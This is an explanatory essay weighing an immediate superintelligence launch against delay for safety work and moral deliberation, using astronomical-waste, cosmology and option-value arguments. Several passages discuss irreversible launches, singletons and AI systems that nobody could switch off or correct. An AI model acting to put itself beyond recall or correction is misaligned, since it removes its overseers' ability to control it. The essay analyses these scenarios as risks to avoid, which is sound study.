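# Launching superintelligence now or deliberating first: the cosmic cost of delay against the value of reflection

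## What is the choice between launching now and deliberating first?

A superintelligence is an artificial intelligence that far outperforms the most capable people at almost every kind of intellectual work, from medical research to military strategy. Nobody has launched one yet. A company or government that builds one will have to decide whether to launch it at once or hold it back while people make it safer and work out what it should be for. Makers can recall most faulty products, such as cars, but a superintelligence might be so powerful that nobody could recall it, switch it off or change its goals. Its goals at launch would then shape events for as long as it ran, which could be a very long time.

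In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares the decision to that of a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a risky operation. The operation may kill the patient, but without it the disease gets worse, and each month brings a small chance of a fatal heart attack. Waiting makes sense if a more skilful surgeon is likely to be available soon. Bostrom offers this comparison as a correction to people who liken building superintelligence to Russian roulette, a game that anyone can safely decline to play.

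The comparison is a good one on that point, but it makes humanity's goal seem clearer than it is. A heart patient knows he wants his health back, whereas people disagree about what a superintelligent system should do with the world, and most have hardly thought about it. A delay could therefore give people time to decide what they want the system to do, as well as time to find the equivalent of a better surgeon.

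### The basic concepts

The standard way to compare options with uncertain outcomes is by their **expected value**, which is the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, added up over all the outcomes. People do this roughly when they carry an umbrella on a cloudy day, accepting a small, certain nuisance to avoid a possible soaking. The probabilities are degrees of belief that the evidence supports. Bostrom (2012) points out in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* that an empty cave is unsafe to enter if you cannot tell whether a lion lives there. Likewise, even if a superintelligent system were in fact harmless, launching it would be a gamble for anyone unable to check.

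**Existential risk** is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. A farm can recover from a bad harvest, but if its owners eat the seed corn, it has no further harvests, even though everyone is well fed that winter. Bostrom sorts existential catastrophes into four classes. Humanity might die out early. It might survive but never develop mature technology (permanent stagnation). It might develop the technology but use it so badly that most of the possible value is permanently lost (flawed realization). Or it might start well and ruin its prospects later. **Launch risk** is the probability that launching a superintelligence itself ends in existential catastrophe. **Background risk** is the yearly probability of such a catastrophe while nobody has launched one.

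A **singleton** is a single decision-making power at the highest level, able to prevent any challenge to itself. A company town, where one firm owns the houses, the shop and the police, is similar on a small scale, except that residents can leave and the law outside still applies. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, gives a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship and a superintelligent machine as examples. The machine could enforce only a few conditions, such as a ban on war, so it need not be oppressive or even noticeable. A good singleton could end arms races that rival states cannot stop by themselves.

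The danger is that a bad singleton would be harder to correct than a bad state. When a state ruins itself today, other states overtake it, some of its people emigrate, and happier countries serve as a model for reformers. Bostrom notes that a singleton would face none of these correctives, and that surveillance and other security technology might make a bad one permanently stable.

An **irreversible launch** means putting into operation a superintelligent system whose aims and control over events nobody can change afterwards. The system's aims are like the terms of a will, which the author can revise only while alive. A singleton is not necessarily irreversible, since a world republic could vote to change course. According to *What is lock-in*, the physicist Jess Riedel counts the values of a single AI agency at the top as locked in if they also stay the same over time.

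*The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes how someone might make a constitution last for ages. That person would give an AI system the power to enforce the constitution, store copies of the system in several places so that no accident destroys them all, and reload the original from time to time to check that its successors keep to the same goals. The result would resemble a Supreme Court that could question Madison and Hamilton and had to accept their answers. Whether the arrangement would last that long is conjecture, because nobody has the technology.

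The **cosmic endowment** is all the matter and energy that a civilisation starting from Earth could ever reach and use. It shrinks a little every year, because stars burn their fuel whether or not anyone uses the light, and the expansion of the universe carries distant galaxies out of reach. Astronomical waste is the value lost while the use of these resources is delayed. Bostrom's most cautious estimate, in *Astronomical Waste* (2003), was more than ten trillion potential lives lost for every second of delay. The term does not cover the loss from extinction, which is far larger.

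How much this matters depends on whose lives count. On the **impersonal view**, possible future people count, whether or not they will come to exist. The **person-affecting view** counts only people who exist now or will exist whatever we choose. For example, when a couple is deciding whether to have a third child, the effects on the parents and their two existing children matter on both views. Only on the impersonal view is the happy life the third child would lead a further reason to have the child.

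In practice, the person-affecting view comes down to the interests of people alive today. Bostrom explained in 2003 why it mostly leaves out people not yet conceived. Any action with large effects on the future also changes which sperm fertilises which egg, so launching in one decade rather than the next would lead to a different set of people. Hardly anyone not yet conceived would exist in both cases.

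### A safer launch and better aims

Delaying the launch can make it less risky. Researchers could use the time to check whether the system pursues the goals its makers intended, fix it where it does not, and develop tests that catch problems early.

Waiting can also improve the aims of a system that works exactly as intended. This work is closer to moral philosophy and politics than to engineering, and tests of obedience do not help, because a system that faithfully carries out bad instructions passes them all. Bostrom imagines a fully reliable genie that offers humanity any future it likes. Even if everyone agreed on one, which is a generous assumption, humanity would still face an existential risk, since it might pick a future that looks best at the moment of choosing and turns out dismal. One of his examples of a flawed realization is a rich and capable civilisation of machines that have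 no conscious experience, so nobody enjoys the wealth.

It is less obvious why mistaken aims would remove *most* of the future's value in ordinary cases, where nobody builds anything so bleak. In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) argue that they would. They separate Surviving, the probability of avoiding a near-worthless future this century, from Flourishing, the expected value of the future if humanity avoids one. They then describe a world that most people would gladly accept: a hundred billion people live free, happy and at peace, the Earth's environment is restored, and even animals suffer little.

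A lot could still be wrong with it. Its people might own conscious digital minds as property, which could be a grave wrong even if those minds enjoyed their work. They might hold a mistaken theory of wellbeing and create blissful beings that know and achieve nothing. If pleasure is what matters, they might make the opposite mistake and spend resources on culture and striving that could have produced more happiness. They might let whoever reaches distant star systems first claim them. Their society might also stay small when a larger one would have contained vastly more good lives. None of these mistakes would necessarily make anyone in that world unhappy, so nobody might complain and the mistakes might go unnoticed.

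Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that the value of a future may behave like a product of factors such as happiness, autonomy and diversity. In a sum, a bad score on one factor would remove only that factor's share, but in a product, a score near zero greatly reduces the total, much as chronic pain can spoil a life that is otherwise going well. An irreversible launch could permanently set all of these scores at once.

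The argument has some historical support. Slavery and the subjugation of women often did not seem obviously wrong to people at the time, and Moorhouse and MacAskill attribute both to prevailing moral beliefs rather than a shortage of resources. This is a reason to doubt that wealth alone will correct future moral errors.

I do not need to be the only judge of how far this goes, since the crux is easy to state.

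Moorhouse and MacAskill define value through gambles. One future is more than twice as good as another if a 50% chance of it, with extinction otherwise, is preferable to getting the other for certain. Anyone who says the pleasant world above forfeits most of the attainable value must therefore be willing to accept a coin toss between something better and extinction. Many people would refuse that gamble. Moorhouse and MacAskill concede that their view is not intuitively obvious, but defend it by arguing that few plausible moral theories count a wide range of futures as nearly ideal. Someone who would rather have the pleasant world for certain has less to gain from deliberating about aims, so their case for waiting rests mostly on safety.

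People can be likely to hit a small target if they aim at it. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) observes that very few ways of shaping metal produce a flying machine, yet aircraft are common because designers aimed at flight. But those designers could crash a prototype and build another, whereas an irreversible launch allows only one attempt. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out the AI company's principles for its models, says humanity need not get everything about the transition right so long as it avoids irrecoverable mistakes. Badly mistaken aims would be irrecoverable under an irreversible launch, so even this fairly relaxed standard requires some thought about aims beforehand. It doesn't specify how much. The philosopher Toby Ord has proposed devoting a whole period to such thought, the long reflection, once existential risk is low.

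Launch value is the expected share of attainable value that a launch at a given date secures. It combines safety with the quality of the aims, and these can overlap because Bostrom's definition of existential catastrophe already includes aims so bad that they leave only a small part of the possible value. A future worth next to nothing therefore counts as launch risk, even if the system did as its makers asked, while a future worth half of what was possible counts toward the quality of the aims. Counting the same loss in both places would overstate the case for waiting.

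### What waiting costs

Waiting has four main costs:

- **Lost resources.** The cosmic endowment shrinks during the wait.
- **Background risk.** A war or an engineered pandemic could end humanity's prospects before any launch. Bostrom expects the danger to grow as powerful technologies other than AI arrive.
- **Deaths of living people.** About 170,000 people die every day of disease, ageing and other causes, by the figure in Bostrom's 2026 paper, whose models weigh such deaths against launch risk. A superintelligence that worked well might save many of them.
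- **Launch by a rival.** Somebody less careful, or with worse aims, may go first.

The importance of these losses differs greatly between the impersonal and person-affecting views. On the person-affecting view, today's deaths are central, and lost galaxies matter little unless people now alive will live long enough to use them. On the impersonal view, today's deaths still count, but so does a future population that could be enormously larger.

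A rival's launch can cancel the gains of waiting. If one developer holds back and another launches, the outcome depends on the second developer's system, however safe it is and whatever its aims. Anthropic gives a version of this worry as its reason for building advanced AI. The company says that if the technology is coming regardless, it would rather have safety-focused developers at the frontier. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in that conclusion, which is a reason to check the argument but doesn't refute it.

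### The simplification of a single launch date

Choosing between launching now and launching later assumes that the launch happens on a particular date. Bostrom (2026) makes this simplification and acknowledges it in a note. Superintelligence may instead arrive through continuous advances, deployments and integration into the economy, with no single moment of launch. Bostrom expects the main considerations to carry over to this more complicated case, but he does not demonstrate that they do.

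He is probably right about the costs of delay, since people keep dying and stars keep burning however deployment proceeds. His point about irreversibility is harder to apply to a gradual rollout, which might let people notice a bad aim in a weak system and correct it, making the early steps less decisive. Or people might lose control through many small decisions, each of them reversible when it was made. A firm may similarly become unable to leave a supplier, without ever deciding to stay, by moving its bookkeeping there, then its payroll, then its purchasing.

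A single date also doesn't distinguish the years before anyone can build the system from any pause between building and deploying it. Bostrom separates these periods in his fuller models because researchers can learn things from the actual system that they cannot learn from earlier ones. Nobody can launch a superintelligence today, so "launching now" means launching as soon as the capability exists.

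If test results come in during the wait, a sensible decision-maker would choose a rule for when to launch rather than fix the date in advance. The rule would be to launch when the results look good enough and keep working until then. Bostrom calls this an optimal policy, and adds that its value depends on whether the people in charge are willing to let the results change their decision. He also grants that nobody fully controls the timing. Companies and governments want different dates, and an attempt by one of them to move the date can have other consequences.

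## How much of the reachable universe is lost for each year of delay?

Each year of delay loses a minute fraction of the cosmic endowment, but the endowment is so large that this fraction represents an enormous number of potential lives. Bostrom, who published an estimate of that number in 2003, argued in the same paper that it does not imply humanity should hurry, although people who have heard only the number tend to conclude that it does.

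### Bostrom's count of lost lives

Bostrom counted only the stars of the Virgo Supercluster, the large group of galaxies that includes our own. This is a small part of what a civilisation could reach, but big enough for his purpose. The astronomer Milan Ćirković had already put the loss at 10⁴⁶ lives per century or more. Bostrom wanted a safer lower bound, because Ćirković's figure assumed that a civilisation could put to use everything that goes to waste as the universe runs down, and no known technology comes close to doing that. His own calculation goes as follows:

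1. The supercluster contains roughly 10¹³ (ten trillion) stars.
2. A computer the size of a planet, drawing on one star and built with advanced nanotechnology, could perform about 10⁴² operations per second. All the stars together could therefore power 10⁵⁵ operations per second.
3. A human brain performs perhaps 10¹⁷ operations per second, and simulating its surroundings would add little. Dividing 10⁵⁵ by 10¹⁷ gives 10³⁸ minds running at once.
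4. If each life lasts about a century, every century of delay costs 10³⁸ lives. A century has about three billion seconds, so the loss is about 3 × 10²⁸ lives per second, which Bostrom rounds to 10²⁹.

The calculation assumes that simulated people have lives worth counting. According to the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki, the underlying assumption is that consciousness and whatever else matters morally about a brain depend on how it functions, not on what it is made of. For readers who doubt this, Bostrom offers a second estimate that counts only biological people. If each star supported ten billion of them, slightly more than now live on Earth, the supercluster would hold 10²³ people, and the loss would be about 3 × 10¹³ lives per second. This is the source of his most cautious figure, more than ten trillion lives per second.

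The two estimates differ by a factor of a million billion, but Bostrom says it matters only that they are huge, not exactly how large they are. Even on the lower estimate, settling the supercluster one second sooner would add more lives than almost any charity could hope to save.

### Why a huge loss is a small reason to hurry

Bostrom argues that delay may lose a great deal of value, but he then reverses his argument. Galaxies last for billions of years, whereas the delays that anyone can realistically affect last for years or decades. Skipping precautions to avoid such a delay would be foolish, because a catastrophe would forfeit the value of all the remaining years.

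If a civilisation could use the supercluster for a billion years, a one-percentage-point chance of losing all of that time would be as bad, in expectation, as certainly losing 1% of it, or ten million years. Galaxies last for several billion years, so Bostrom concludes that cutting existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of over ten million years. Someone who wants as many worthwhile lives as possible should therefore prioritise making sure that settlement happens at all.

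The uncertainty about simulated minds does not affect this comparison. If each star could support a trillion times more lives than Bostrom supposed, the losses from a year's delay and from extinction would both be a trillion times larger, so their ratio would stay the same. A decision about when to launch therefore depends on the *share* of the endowment that a year of delay destroys.

Using the share assumes that value rises in proportion to resources, so that a civilisation with twice as many galaxies is twice as good. Bostrom makes the weaker assumption that at least a significant part of what matters adds up in this way. If each extra galaxy adds less value than the one before, the case for hurrying is weaker still, because a delay would lose only the least valuable galaxies, while extinction would lose them all.

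### Ord's measurement of the shrinking universe

Space is expanding, and the expansion is speeding up. Light that leaves Earth today will never reach the most distant galaxies, because the gap in front of it will grow faster than the light can cross it. *The Edges of Our Universe* (Ord, 2021) calls the region that something leaving Earth now could still reach the "affectable universe". It is a sphere with a radius of 16.5 billion light years and contains about 20 billion galaxies, less than 5% of those astronomers can currently observe.

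Ord gives distances on the scale of today's universe and leaves out later stretching, which makes the annual loss easy to calculate. A light signal that leaves next year instead of now will get one light year less far, so the radius falls by one light year. The lost region is a thin shell on the outside of the sphere. Because volume depends on the cube of the radius, the share of volume lost is three times the share of radius lost:

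3 × (1 ÷ 16.5 billion) ≈ 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ per year

Each year of delay loses about one part in 5.5 billion of the reachable universe. Ord rounds this to one part in five billion, which gives a resource loss rate (d) of 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. At that rate, someone with $1 million would lose about a fiftieth of a cent a year.

The loss is still large in absolute terms. Ord puts it at three galaxies a year on average, or thousands of stars every second. (The figure of three comes from his unrounded estimate of 17.5 billion galaxies.) Whole clusters become unreachable together, so the loss varies from year to year. In *The precipice*, Ord (2020) argues that the relative loss is what matters and that it is slow, though he grants that galaxies receding beyond reach might seem to call for a desperate rush.

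These figures assume travel at the speed of light, which no spacecraft could quite reach, but the share lost is almost the same for any craft that keeps up a constant fraction of that speed. A craft travelling at a tenth of the speed of light can reach a tenth as far, and so only a thousandth of the volume. Leaving a year late shortens its reach by a tenth of a light year, which is the same fraction of its smaller radius as one light year is of the full radius.

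The expansion of space gradually slows a coasting craft, so Ord suggests maintaining a constant speed through continuous thrust or a series of shorter trips, each beginning with a fresh acceleration. He finds that the proportional loss from delay is about the same for speeds between 2% and 100% of the speed of light. Below 2%, the loss depends on how nearby galaxies are arranged. Below about 0.2%, a craft may be unable to leave the Milky Way.

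### Starlight burned during the wait

Ord's rate covers only the galaxies that move out of reach. Delay also loses the starlight radiated during the wait, and how much that adds depends on what a future civilisation can use as fuel. Stars turn less than 0.1% of their mass into starlight, whereas matter dropped into a black hole releases 5.7% of its mass as light. A civilisation that could collect that light would have much more energy than the stars ever radiate. The engineering is speculative, but Ord concludes that the lost starlight is insignificant if a civilisation can tap any reasonable fraction of the energy in ordinary matter.

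If starlight were the only usable energy, the loss would still be modest. A star like the Sun burns for about ten billion years, so it uses roughly one part in ten billion of its lifetime supply each year. Adding that to Ord's rate would raise the total annual loss from about two parts in ten billion to three. The smallest stars burn for trillions of years, so they lose a far smaller fraction each year.

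Bostrom estimated the lives lost per second of delay by counting those that the unused power of stars could have supported. But if most of the usable energy stays in matter until someone extracts it, many of those lives are postponed rather than lost.

### The loss for different delays

The loss for delays of various lengths, at Ord's rounded rate, is as follows:

| Delay | Share of endowment lost | As a fraction | Galaxies lost, at three a year |
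|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.00000002% | 1 in 5 billion | 3 |
| 100 years | 0.000002% | 1 in 50 million | 300 |
| 10,000 years | 0.0002% | 1 in 500,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 million years | 0.02% | 1 in 5,000 | 3 million |

Dividing one percentage point by the annual loss gives 0.01 ÷ (2 × 10⁻¹⁰), or 50 million years. If lost resources are the only harm from delay, raising the expected share of value secured by one percentage point is worth a wait of up to 50 million years. This is five times Bostrom's figure because he used a round billion years for the life of a galaxy and gave his result only as a minimum. By either figure, a one-point improvement outweighs the resources lost in a delay of years or decades.

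Even 50 million years is slightly too low, because a delay wastes resources only if somebody survives to use them. If humanity has an 80% chance of surviving, the expected loss from delay is 80% as large, and one percentage point of survival probability is worth more than 60 million years of delay.

Ord says a year's delay would also be worthwhile if, instead of improving safety, it raised the quality of what our civilisation achieves in each galaxy by one part in five billion. He was discussing when to send out spacecraft, but the same comparison applies to the aims of a superintelligent system. A century of moral and political argument would need to improve the outcome by only one part in 50 million to make up for the galaxies lost in the meantime.

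Multiplying the annual rate by the number of years gives the wrong answer for very long delays. Ord estimates that waiting a billion years would put about 20% of the reachable galaxies out of reach, and waiting ten billion years about 80%. After roughly 150 billion years, we could reach only the Local Group, the 55 or so galaxies that gravity holds together with ours. On the impersonal view, delay would therefore be a terrible mistake only if it lasted a very long time.

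### A check from the age of the universe

Ord's rate depends on a particular model of the cosmos. Paul Christiano reached a similar figure with hardly any cosmology in his 2013 blog post *Astronomical waste*. The universe has existed for more than ten billion years, so if natural processes had been destroying its potential much faster than one part in ten billion a year, little should be left by now. The rate could be much higher today if the destruction sped up just as people arrived, but that would be quite a coincidence.

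This argument is attractive because it covers processes nobody has discovered. It gives only a rough estimate, and Ord's rate is about twice Christiano's bound. That is close enough for such a simple argument, because any plausible improvement in safety or aims would be thousands of times larger than either figure.

By Ord's figures, a signal that left at the Big Bang could eventually have reached galaxies that are now 62.9 billion light years away, compared with 16.5 billion for a signal leaving today. The reachable volume has therefore fallen by about 98%, almost all of it before humans existed. The annual loss is still small, because a fall of that size over 13.8 billion years, at a constant proportional rate, is about three parts in ten billion a year, close to the present rate.

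Long survival is good evidence about gradual losses, which leave observers alive to measure them, but poor evidence about an event that would destroy the observers too, because nobody would be left to record it. Such an event would, however, count as existential risk rather than astronomical waste. Christiano's reasoning also cannot rule out something new in the cosmos, such as a civilisation that has recently begun to spread.

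### If dark energy is changing

Cosmologists attribute the accelerating expansion to dark energy, an unknown form of energy that fills space. Ord's numbers assume that its density stays constant, which means that *w*, its pressure divided by its energy density, is exactly −1. Ord reports that measurements put *w* within about 10% of that value.

Some newer evidence suggests that dark energy is not constant. The Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI) maps the positions of millions of galaxies. In March 2025 the DESI collaboration reported that weakening dark energy fit its maps, combined with other data, better than constant dark energy did. The preference ranged from 2.8 to 4.2 standard deviations, depending on which supernova dataset the researchers included, which is below the five that physicists usually want before they claim a discovery.

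If dark energy is weakening, delay probably puts less of the universe out of reach than Ord says. For values of *w* between −1 and −1/3, the expansion keeps accelerating and his results remain roughly right. Above −1/3, it stops accelerating, and a civilisation with enough time could reach galaxies at any distance. Ord cautions that the gain might be smaller than it sounds, because most matter may have decayed by the time anyone arrived, and other civilisations would probably have claimed a share.

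A value of *w* below −1 would be worse, because the expansion would eventually tear apart galaxies, planets and atoms in an event that cosmologists call the Big Rip. This would give civilisation a firm but distant deadline. With *w* at −1.1, at the edge of the range Ord reports, the standard formula puts the Big Rip more than 100 billion years away.

### If aliens are on their way

Competition is a more serious challenge, because another civilisation could take galaxies much faster than the expansion of space removes them. Bostrom noted in a footnote that the larger the region we consider, the less certain we can be that nobody else will have colonised parts of it first.

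Seeing no competing civilisations in the sky is only limited evidence that none are spreading towards us, and the fastest ones are the hardest to rule out this way. Ord, drawing partly on work by the physicist S. Jay Olson, explains that a civilisation expanding at half the speed of light would already have come halfway to us when we first saw it. One expanding at close to the speed of light would arrive almost as soon as it became visible.

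In *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2021), the economist Robin Hanson and three colleagues estimate how common such civilisations are. They argue that humanity has appeared surprisingly early in cosmic history, and that this makes sense if expanding civilisations will soon fill the universe, leaving no room for latecomers. On their estimates, such civilisations already control 40% to 50% of the universe's volume, and our descendants could meet one in 200 million to two billion years. Each would end up with at most about 30 million galaxies, well under 1% of the 20 billion in Ord's sphere.

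For a rough estimate, suppose aliens are approaching from every side at the speed our own craft will travel, and that their frontier will meet ours in 200 million years if we set out now. If we leave a year late, the frontiers will meet half a year's travel closer to us. The radius of the region we can reach shrinks by one part in 400 million, and its volume by three times as much, or about one part in 130 million.

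That is roughly 40 times Ord's rate, so the presence of aliens could change the estimate a good deal, though it affects the decision much less. Even with the earliest meeting date in Hanson's range, a gain of one percentage point of value would still justify a delay of about 1.3 million years. With the later date of two billion years, it would justify a delay of about 13 million years.

Competition with aliens may also reduce the loss from delay. The galaxies that become unreachable each year are the most distant ones, and aliens would probably have taken many of those before our craft arrived, so we would lose nothing when those galaxies became unreachable. Galaxies that aliens settle are also not necessarily wasted, because the aliens may have good lives there. On the impersonal view, there is no obvious reason to prefer human lives to equally good alien ones, though the aliens' lives might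 turn out to be much worse.

### If computing gets cheaper with time

In 2017 Anders Sandberg, Stuart Armstrong and Milan Ćirković proposed that a civilisation might gain by waiting. Their aestivation hypothesis, named after animals that sleep through hot summers, is that advanced aliens could be lying dormant until the universe cools. It rests on Landauer's principle, that the minimum energy needed to erase a bit of information is proportional to temperature.

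Space is now 2.7 degrees above absolute zero, and it gets colder as it expands. Ord calculates that in 500 billion years it will be about a trillion times colder, so the same energy could erase a trillion times as many bits. The temperature should reach its minimum after about 1.4 trillion years, when the same energy could erase around 10³⁰ times as many bits as today. If most future lives run on computers, nearly all of the value would come from using energy very late.

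In a 2019 rebuttal, Charles Bennett, Robin Hanson and Jess Riedel pointed out that the hypothesis assumes a computer can get rid of its waste entropy, or disorder, only by sending it into the background of space. Today's universe contains huge physical systems that are far from maximum disorder, and a computer could use those instead. Erasing each bit this way would use up one unit of existing order whatever the date, so waiting for a colder background doesn't help. The rebuttal looks right. Ord adds that reliable hardware may be impossible at such low temperatures.

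The dispute over the aestivation hypothesis makes little difference to the launch date. If the hypothesis is right, using resources early matters less, but a civilisation that planned to sleep for a trillion years would still want to collect its matter first, before the expansion of the universe carried it away. It would lose about one part in five billion of the reachable universe for each year of delay.

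### What would make the loss large

A year's delay would put even a thousandth of a percent of the reachable universe out of reach only if the loss rate were 50,000 times higher than Ord's estimate. At that rate, most of the reachable universe would become unreachable within about 100,000 years. No known astronomical process works that fast. By the same rough calculation, aliens travelling at nearly the speed of light could cause such rapid losses only if they already surrounded us at a distance of about 300,000 light years, far nearer than the Andromeda galaxy.

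A strong preference for earlier benefits could also increase the loss from delay. Someone who values benefits 1% less for each year they lie in the future will think a year's delay loses 1% of the total value, which is 50 million times Ord's rate. But the same person must treat a galaxy settled in a billion years as worth practically nothing. The urgency would then come from benefits in the next few centuries, and the cosmic endowment would no longer matter to the argument. Bostrom says his conclusion holds with some discounting, but that discounting would have to be much weaker than 1% a year for ever.

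All of these estimates measure delay in *expansion*, which may not be the same as delay in launching a superintelligence. Suppose a system launched in 2040 would need a century to build the industry for interstellar travel. Launching it in 2060 instead would delay the first craft by at most 20 years, and by less if people spent those years on work the system would otherwise have had to do. If the system would have waited anyway while people decided whether to settle other galaxies, the later launch might cause no loss of resources.

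Better spacecraft could also offset the loss. A hundred years of delay would cause no net loss of galaxies if it made the craft faster by about one part in 165 million. A launch delay could cause a longer delay in expansion if, for example, a war broke out during the wait and ruined the world's industry. If recovery took a thousand years, the war would be a catastrophe for the people who lived through it, but it would reduce the reachable resources by one part in five million.

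## How much could deliberation before launch improve the outcome?

A very small improvement in the outcome would make up for the resources lost during deliberation, but deliberation might not improve the outcome at all. People could deliberate for a century and then launch the system they would have launched at the start. The gain depends on how likely they are to learn something that changes their choice and how much better the new choice would be.

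### Quasi-option value

In the 1970s, economists studying wilderness preservation worked out how to value this kind of delay. Suppose a government can flood a wild valley for a hydroelectric dam now, or decide in ten years. Nobody knows how much people will come to value the valley, but ten years of visitor numbers would help the government estimate it. If the government waits, it can study those numbers and still build the dam, but if it builds now, it may learn that the valley was worth more than the electricity when it is too late to save the valley.

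Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, showed that the chance of learning more strengthens the case for leaving a valley undammed. A comparison of expected costs and benefits that ignores this chance makes the dam look better than it is. It omits the **quasi-option value**, which is the extra value of keeping a choice open when better information will arrive before the decision is due. Henry (1974), in *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets*, also developed the idea that year. Arrow and Fisher's argument applies even to someone who has no dislike of risk and cares only about expected value.

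According to the OECD, an intergovernmental body that advises on economic policy, this value arises when a decision is irreversible, its effects are uncertain, and waiting offers a chance to learn more. If the dam were easy to remove, the government could build it and correct the mistake later. If no new information were coming, waiting for it would be pointless. The effects of an irreversible launch are plainly uncertain, so anyone comparing launch dates should treat losing the chance to use later information as a disadvantage of launching early. The size of that disadvantage depends on how much people would learn by waiting.

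Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, points out that Arrow and Fisher assumed information arrives with time whether or not anyone builds. If the government could learn about dams only by building one, building would have some information value too. The assumption fits moral learning fairly well, because philosophers can argue about aims whether or not anyone has launched a superintelligence. It fits safety research less well, because some of that research requires the actual system.

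Economists have also found exceptions to the rule that irreversibility favours waiting, mostly where an investor chooses how much to build. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* concludes that the rule holds more widely than economists had recognised, but can fail when people are very reluctant to shift consumption from one period to another. An irreversible launch is closer to the all-or-nothing choice in Arrow and Fisher's original work than to a choice of how much to build.

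### A choice between two sets of aims

Suppose a developer has to choose between two sets of aims for a superintelligent system, such as creating the happiest possible minds or letting people and their descendants live however they choose. The system is safe with either set. The developer thinks there is a 60% chance that the first set is right and a 40% chance that the second is. Launching with the right aims secures all the attainable value, which counts as 1, and launching with the wrong ones secures 0.1.

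If the developer launches now, the best choice is the first set, and the launch value is:

0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.64

Now suppose that a century of study would identify the right aims with 90% accuracy, whichever they are. Following the study gives:

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.91

A century of deliberation raises the launch value by 0.27. The delay loses about 2 parts in 100 million of the cosmic endowment, so the gain is more than ten million times the loss.

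An analyst who ignored the chance of learning would value launching now at 0.64 and launching the same system in a century at 0.64 minus a tiny loss of resources, and so would recommend launching now. That comparison omits the quasi-option value, which is 0.27. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, distinguishes quasi-option value from the value of information in the decision as a whole, but in this example the two differ only by the tiny loss of resources.

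A less accurate study can be worth nothing, even if it is better than a coin toss. Suppose the study is 55% accurate and favours the second set of aims. Combining this finding with the original odds gives the second set a weight of 0.4 × 0.55 = 0.22 and the first a weight of 0.6 × 0.45 = 0.27. The first is still more likely to be right, so the developer launches with it. The developer would also have launched with the first set if the study had favoured it, so the century of study adds nothing.

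This remains true up to an accuracy of 60%, at which a study favouring the second set leaves the two equally likely. Above 60%, each extra percentage point adds 0.009:

| Accuracy of the study | Launch value after study | Gain over launching now |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.64 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.64 | 0 |
| 61% | 0.649 | 0.009 |
| 75% | 0.775 | 0.135 |
| 90% | 0.91 | 0.27 |
| 100% | 1 | 0.36 |

Even if the study is only 61% accurate, the gain is several hundred thousand times the resources lost in a century of waiting. The calculation therefore depends far more on whether the study is 59% or 61% accurate than on the resources lost by waiting.

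If a study is accurate enough to follow, the gain is the difference in value between right and wrong aims, multiplied by the study's accuracy minus the developer's initial confidence. If the wrong aims still secured a value of 0.9, the 90% accurate study would add only 0.03. A developer who began 95% sure of the first set would be right to ignore that study. The value of deliberating therefore depends heavily on how sure anyone should be of their present moral views.

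### Reasons to doubt present moral views

Williams (2015), in *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe*, argues that modern Western society is probably committing some serious, large-scale wrong without knowing it. His first argument is that almost every earlier society enslaved people, tortured prisoners or oppressed whole groups, and many of those responsible were proud of it. The Romans thought themselves civilised because they had abolished human sacrifice, but they still crucified people and kept slaves. Williams's parents grew up when Americans took racial segregation for granted. If today's values are correct, his generation was the first to find them obvious, which would be remarkable luck.

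Williams grants that some generation may eventually get everything right. But he expects that generation's parents to have gotten nearly everything right, and our parents did not.

A harder problem for the historical argument is that it relies on present values to judge the past. Values have trended towards modern ones by definition, so a modern person will see improvement whether or not there has been any. Someone who accepts this might conclude from history only that values change. That would hardly be a reason to fix today's values permanently, since it gives no assurance that they are better than the ones they replaced.

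Williams's second argument is about probability. Suppose someone is 95% confident that society is not making a catastrophic mistake about abortion, and equally confident about prisons, global poverty and a dozen other issues. If these 15 judgements are independent, the probability that all of them are right is 0.95^15, or about 46%, so the person should think society is more likely than not to be making at least one catastrophic mistake.

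The figure depends heavily on the assumption that the errors are independent. If errors always occurred together, so that a society with good judgement got everything right and one with bad judgement got everything wrong, the chance of at least one error would be just 5%. If no two errors could occur together, it would be 75%. Some are mutually exclusive, since a country cannot punish the same criminals both too harshly and too leniently. Williams also thinks a full list would be much longer than 15 and would have to include mistakes nobody has thought of yet.

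The argument seems strong enough to show that no one should be 95% confident in a complete set of aims for the universe, even if they feel 95% sure of each part. It is less useful for estimating how much value a mistake would lose, because Williams considers wrongs that have around a million victims a year and that later generations can put right.

Williams gives the example of the Corwin Amendment, which Congress passed in 1861. It would have barred the federal government from abolishing slavery and made the bar itself unamendable. Its supporters hoped to prevent a civil war, but the states never ratified it. Williams argues that even defenders of slavery should have opposed the amendment, because they might have been wrong. An irreversible launch could bind the future in the same way, and no later war or vote could undo it.

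### How much value a mistake could forfeit

In *Better Futures*, the collection that includes *No Easy Eutopia*, MacAskill (2025) roughly estimates the possible loss. Suppose humanity has an 80% chance of avoiding a near-term catastrophe, and that if it does, the future will be 10% as good as it could be. Removing the risk of catastrophe entirely would add 0.2 × 0.1, or 2% of the attainable value. Making every surviving future as good as possible would add 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%, which is 36 times as much.

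These are upper limits, and nobody knows how close deliberation could come to them. MacAskill regards this doubt as the strongest argument against his own position. The 10% figure is also uncertain. He put it below 1% in an earlier book, raised it to nearly 10% in response to new arguments, and later settled on 5% to 10%.

A toy model by Moorhouse and MacAskill shows how a figure that low could arise when value is a product of factors. They give each of five factors a random score between 0 and 1 and multiply the scores. The average result is about 0.03, while the best result in a thousand is around 0.48, so an average future achieves about 7% of the value of a very lucky one.

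In this model, most of the gain from deliberation comes from the last factors people work out. If they learned how to get a perfect score on one of the five factors, the average result would rise from 0.03 to 0.06. Doing the same for a second factor would raise it to about 0.13, a third to 0.25, a fourth to 0.5 and the last to 1. A short deliberation that worked out only three factors would therefore leave most of the attainable value unsecured.

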